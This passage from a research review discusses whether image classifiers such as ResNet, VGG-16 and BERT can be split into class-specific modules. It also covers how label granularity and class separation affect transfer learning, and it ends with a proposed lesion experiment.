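The detectors show that the early layers and a tenth of the late channels are enough to recognise a class fairly well, but not that other classes can be recognised without those channels. Suppose the cat and dog detectors each use 52 channels in some layer and share 40 of them. Both detectors could work alone, but removing the dog channels from the full network would leave only 12 of the cat channels. Only a lesion test on the full network could settle whether this happens, and Yu and colleagues did not run one.

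### One module per class

Software engineers want to reuse or replace parts of a classifier as they do parts of a program. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2021) split ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet into class modules. To build a dog module, they run the dog training images through the network and keep every unit that is active for at least one image. They then bring back some units that respond to other classes, so that the module can also recognise what is not a dog. Finally, they merge the outputs of all other classes into one and remove late units that mainly support this merged output.

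When all the modules voted on each image, accuracy was 1.77 percentage points lower than in the original networks. But the modules were large. Pan and Rajan report an average Jaccard overlap of 0.63 between each module and the whole network, which is roughly the module's density because the network contains the module. Two random parts of that density would already have an overlap of 0.46, and the overlap between modules isn't reported, so it is unclear whether different classes had different parts.

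Pan and Rajan combined pairs of modules from the same network into two-class classifiers, which were on average 2.5 points more accurate than networks trained from scratch on the two classes. The modules had an advantage because their original networks had also learned from images of many other classes. When the two modules came from different datasets, the combination was 12.06 points less accurate than a newly trained network. Adjusting each module to reject the other's class reduced the gap to 7.63 points.

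Reusing modules emitted about 24 times less carbon than training a new network for a fixed number of epochs, and replacing modules emitted 42 times less. These figures exclude the emissions from first splitting the network into modules, which were equivalent to 116 pounds of carbon dioxide for a CIFAR-10 network and 3,800 pounds for a network with 200 classes. An engineer who needs only one small classifier might therefore do better to train it from scratch.

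### Training for separation

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modularizing while Training*, train a network so that it will be easy to split. They add a small network to each convolutional layer that chooses which channels to use for each image. Training then minimises

classification error + α(1 − S₁) + βS₂

where S₁ is the average similarity between the choices for two images of the same class, and S₂ is the average similarity for two images of different classes. The penalties therefore encourage the network to use the same channels for all dogs and different channels for dogs and cats. A module contains the channels chosen for more than 90% of the images of its class.

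They compared their method with CNNSplitter, which searches for modules after ordinary training. The table gives averages for two small convolutional networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers.

| | CNNSplitter | Training for modules |
|---|---|---|
| Channels kept in a module | 56.8% | 14.6% |
| Jaccard overlap between modules | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 0.40 | 0.08 |
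| Accuracy on all classes | 89.8% | 91.5% |
| Time to train and split the network | 229 minutes | 108 minutes |

The original networks had an accuracy of 92.7% and took 53 minutes to train, so training for modules lowered accuracy by about one point and took about twice as long. Much of the fall in overlap comes from the modules being smaller. But with CNNSplitter, the overlap was 30% of the way from chance to complete overlap, compared with only 16% with the new method, so training also made the modules more distinct.

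Qi and colleagues then merged modules from VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to recognise smaller sets of classes. The two-class versions kept 34% of the channels on average and needed 80% less computation than the full networks. The ten-class versions kept 83% of the channels. After a few epochs of further training, the merged modules were about 0.8 points less accurate than the full networks.

The sets of classes were chosen at random, but the same modules could be used to test whether the modules of related classes share parts. If they do, merging the modules of five animals should produce a smaller network than merging those of three animals and two vehicles.

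Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, apply similar penalties directly to the activations, without an added network that chooses channels. A third penalty reduces the number of active units. Training took 33% longer than usual, and average accuracy was almost unchanged (83.7%, compared with 83.9%). Their modules could be combined without further training, and for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 the combinations averaged 78.2% accuracy, the same as the ordinary network. Modules made by Qi's method reached only 6.8% in this test, but that method includes further training, which Ngo and colleagues left out.

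Their overlap figures need converting because they are percentages of all the weights in the network, not of the weights in the modules. In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a module contained 2.7% of the network's weights and two modules shared 1.4%. About half of each module's weights were therefore also in the other, and the Jaccard overlap was 0.014/(0.027 + 0.027 − 0.014), or 0.35. The shared weights made up over 99% of each of the first three convolutional layers but less than 0.15% of each of the last three.

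Ngo and colleagues also trained networks on 100 random ImageNet classes and on 100 dog breeds. The table shows their averages converted to approximate Jaccard overlaps.

| Network | Classes | Weights kept in a module | Overlap between modules | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Random | 8.8% | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| VGG-16 | Dog breeds | 7.9% | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| MobileNet | Random | 84.3% | 0.90 | 0.73 |
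| MobileNet | Dog breeds | 72.7% | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-18 | Random | 98.2% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-18 | Dog breeds | 99.1% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In VGG-16 and MobileNet, the modules for dog breeds were smaller than those for random classes but overlapped more. This supports the claim that related classes share more parts, and it happened even though the training penalised sharing. However, the comparison is between networks trained on different classes rather than between related and unrelated classes in one network. Dog breeds also look alike, so appearance could explain the difference.

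These networks do not have a separate module for each class. A dog module in VGG-16 contained 7.9% of the network's weights, and another dog module shared 7.4% of the network's weights with it, so only about 0.5% were in the first module but not the second. In ResNet-18, each module was almost the whole network. The number of classes alone can't explain this much overlap, because modules overlapped by only about 0.40 to 0.47 when the same three kinds of network were trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

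In another experiment, Ngo and colleagues replaced one class's score in a weak network with the score from a stronger network's module, then trained a small extra layer to make the scores comparable. Accuracy on that class rose by 12 points on average. Running the whole stronger network and using only its score for that class would probably give a similar gain, so the module saves computation but isn't necessary for the improvement.

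None of these methods builds modules for superclasses. The closest is *HSD-CNN* (SaiRam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2018). According to Pan and Rajan, it turns a classifier into a tree by grouping similar classes into branches and dividing each branch further. It then copies the original weights into the tree and trains it. A branch could be reused for its own classes, but because of the further training, it may not have existed as a module in the original network.

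### Testing accuracy and separation together

A decomposition can keep its accuracy by giving every class nearly the same parts, or keep its parts separate by sacrificing accuracy. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, therefore require both. They learn a mask for each class while leaving the network's weights unchanged, then combine the resulting components. To pass their test, a decomposition must meet three conditions:

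- The combined components give a different answer from the original network on at most 10% of the images about which that network is least certain.
- No two components have a Jaccard overlap above 0.5.
- Each component leaves out at least 30% of the network.

The first condition uses the 20% of images where the network's two highest scores are closest. Testing on easy images could miss a problem, since a damaged network may still tell a typical cat from a typical dog.

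Lee and colleagues could not split ResNet-34 or DeiT-small, a vision transformer, into distinct components that preserved the networks' answers on CIFAR-10. Removing whole units made the components distinct but changed too many answers. Removing individual weights could preserve the answers, but only when the components were almost identical. They conclude that these networks recognise classes using features spread across many shared units. Their results cover only ten classes and a few methods of choosing what to remove, so a better search might still find a way to split the networks.

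BERT, a language model, passed when it sorted texts into 14 categories. The combined components disagreed with it on 5.2% of the uncertain texts, and no two components had an overlap above 0.36. BERT failed when it sorted news articles into four categories, where the combined components disagreed with it on 21%.

Lee and colleagues interpret BERT's success as evidence of sparse, class-specific components. But each component kept half of the units, and the overlap of 0.36 between the two components is barely above the 0.33 expected for two random halves. At that overlap, they share more than half of their units. BERT may have enough spare units for many different halves to work. Training two masks for the same category from different starting points would help to settle this. If their overlap were also about 0.36, the differences between categories would not be evidence of class-specific parts.

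### Label granularity and transfer

The modules described so far recognise classes that the original network was trained on. Transfer learning uses a trained network to learn new classes. A common method is to freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its last hidden layer. Another is fine-tuning, which continues training the network itself on the new classes.

Training on finer categories might produce more useful features, because the network has to detect smaller differences. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) tested this by using CLIP to group similar photographs within each ImageNet class, which gave 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 labels in total. It trained ResNet-50 on these labels, then fine-tuned the network on the original 1,000 classes.

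The error was between 23.4% and 23.5% in all three cases, which the paper describes as a negative result. It suggests that the finer classes had too few images. ImageNet has about 1,000 training images per class, so dividing a class into eight leaves about 125 in each group. The new labels may also have been unhelpful because they were based on similarities between photographs. They might separate beagles on grass from beagles on sofas, which would not teach the network to recognise finer kinds of dog.

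For video, by contrast, *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning* (2018) found that the level of detail in the training task strongly affected the quality of the features, and it recommends detailed tasks such as writing captions. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) notes that studies of networks trained on subsets of ImageNet reached conflicting conclusions about whether the number of classes or the number of images per class matters more. Finer labels therefore don't always improve transfer, and their effect probably depends on how many images each label has and what distinctions the labels add.

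*Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) provides some evidence that networks transfer better to classes related to those they were trained on. It compares a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with one trained on iNaturalist. The paper's granularity score is higher when a dataset's classes are easier to separate using a network's features. Dog breeds scored much higher with the ImageNet network, and bird species with the iNaturalist network. Across seven datasets, the score had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy after transfer.

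This fits the training data, since ImageNet has many dog breeds and iNaturalist has many wild species. But the dog dataset, Stanford Dogs, takes its photographs and 120 breeds from ImageNet, so the ImageNet network had already been trained on those breeds. The result for dogs is poor evidence about transfer to related classes that a network was not trained on. Both results come from whole networks, so they do not show which parts made the difference.

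### Class separation and transfer

A network that separates its training classes very clearly can be worse at learning new ones. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) examines training objectives that improve accuracy on the original classes but produce features that transfer less well. It links the weaker transfer to greater class separation, which means that images of the same class have similar representations and images of different classes do not.

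A small example shows why this can happen. Two networks have learned to tell dogs from trucks, and each represents an image by two numbers.

| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haired dog | (4, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Short-haired dog | (4, −1) | (4, 0) |
| Red truck | (−4, 1) | (−4, 0) |
| White truck | (−4, −1) | (−4, 0) |

Both networks separate dogs from trucks perfectly. The difference between the two classes accounts for 16/17 (94%) of the variation in network A and all of it in network B. Network B therefore has higher class separation, but it has lost the difference between long-haired and short-haired dogs, so a linear classifier could learn to tell them apart only from network A's features.

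Training methods that create modules could make transfer harder. Ngo and colleagues push the activations for all images of a class towards the same pattern, which could remove differences needed for a new task. They tested their modules only on classes that the networks had been trained on, so the effect on transfer is unknown.

Dropout may involve the same trade-off. Csordás and colleagues found that dropout made a network rely more on weights exclusive to one class. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* cites earlier work in which dropout increased class separation on CIFAR-10, and other work in which it produced features that transferred worse. Together, these findings suggest that a network that is easier to divide by class may be less useful for learning new classes, but they come from different experiments and don't prove that exclusive weights cause poor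 transfer.

### Do shared parts transfer to relatives?

The parts of a network that beagles and poodles share may help it learn another dog breed, depending on what it has to learn about that breed. The next table shows how two units in an imaginary network respond to two new breeds, a spitz with pointed ears and a spaniel with drooping ears.

| Unit | Spitz | Spaniel | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for every known dog breed | 5 | 5 | 0 |
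| Used for a few dog breeds and for church spires | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit is the obvious one to keep if the aim is to find parts that dogs share. It distinguishes both new breeds from trucks, but not from each other. The second unit can tell the two breeds apart, although it is also used for an unrelated class. Parts shared by all dogs may therefore help to recognise a new dog as a dog without helping to identify its breed.

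None of the studies of class modules selects the parts of a network that serve one superclass and then uses them to learn new members of it. To try this, researchers could train a network on ImageNet with 20 dog breeds and 20 kinds of vehicle left out. They would then lesion units in the late layers to find those that many of the remaining dog breeds depend on and most other classes do not, and select vehicle units in the same way.

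They would then freeze the network and train linear classifiers on the held-out classes. Each classifier would use only the dog units, only the vehicle units, or a random set of units from the same layers, matched for size and activity. If shared parts transfer better to related classes, the dog units should work best for new dogs and the vehicle units best for new vehicles. Both results are needed to support this claim, as in a double dissociation. The researchers should also test distinguishing new dogs from other objects separately from telling new breeds apart, since the shared units may help with only one.

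A further comparison could test whether any advantage comes from a shared category or from appearing in similar photographs. Traffic lights, parking meters and street signs are not vehicles, but they often appear beside roads. If units selected for those classes helped with new vehicles as much as the vehicle units did, the advantage would more likely come from the shared setting.

The researchers should also train a classifier on all the units in the same layers. If it were more accurate than the classifiers trained on each selection, even with few training images, cutting out a part of the network might save computation but would not improve transfer.
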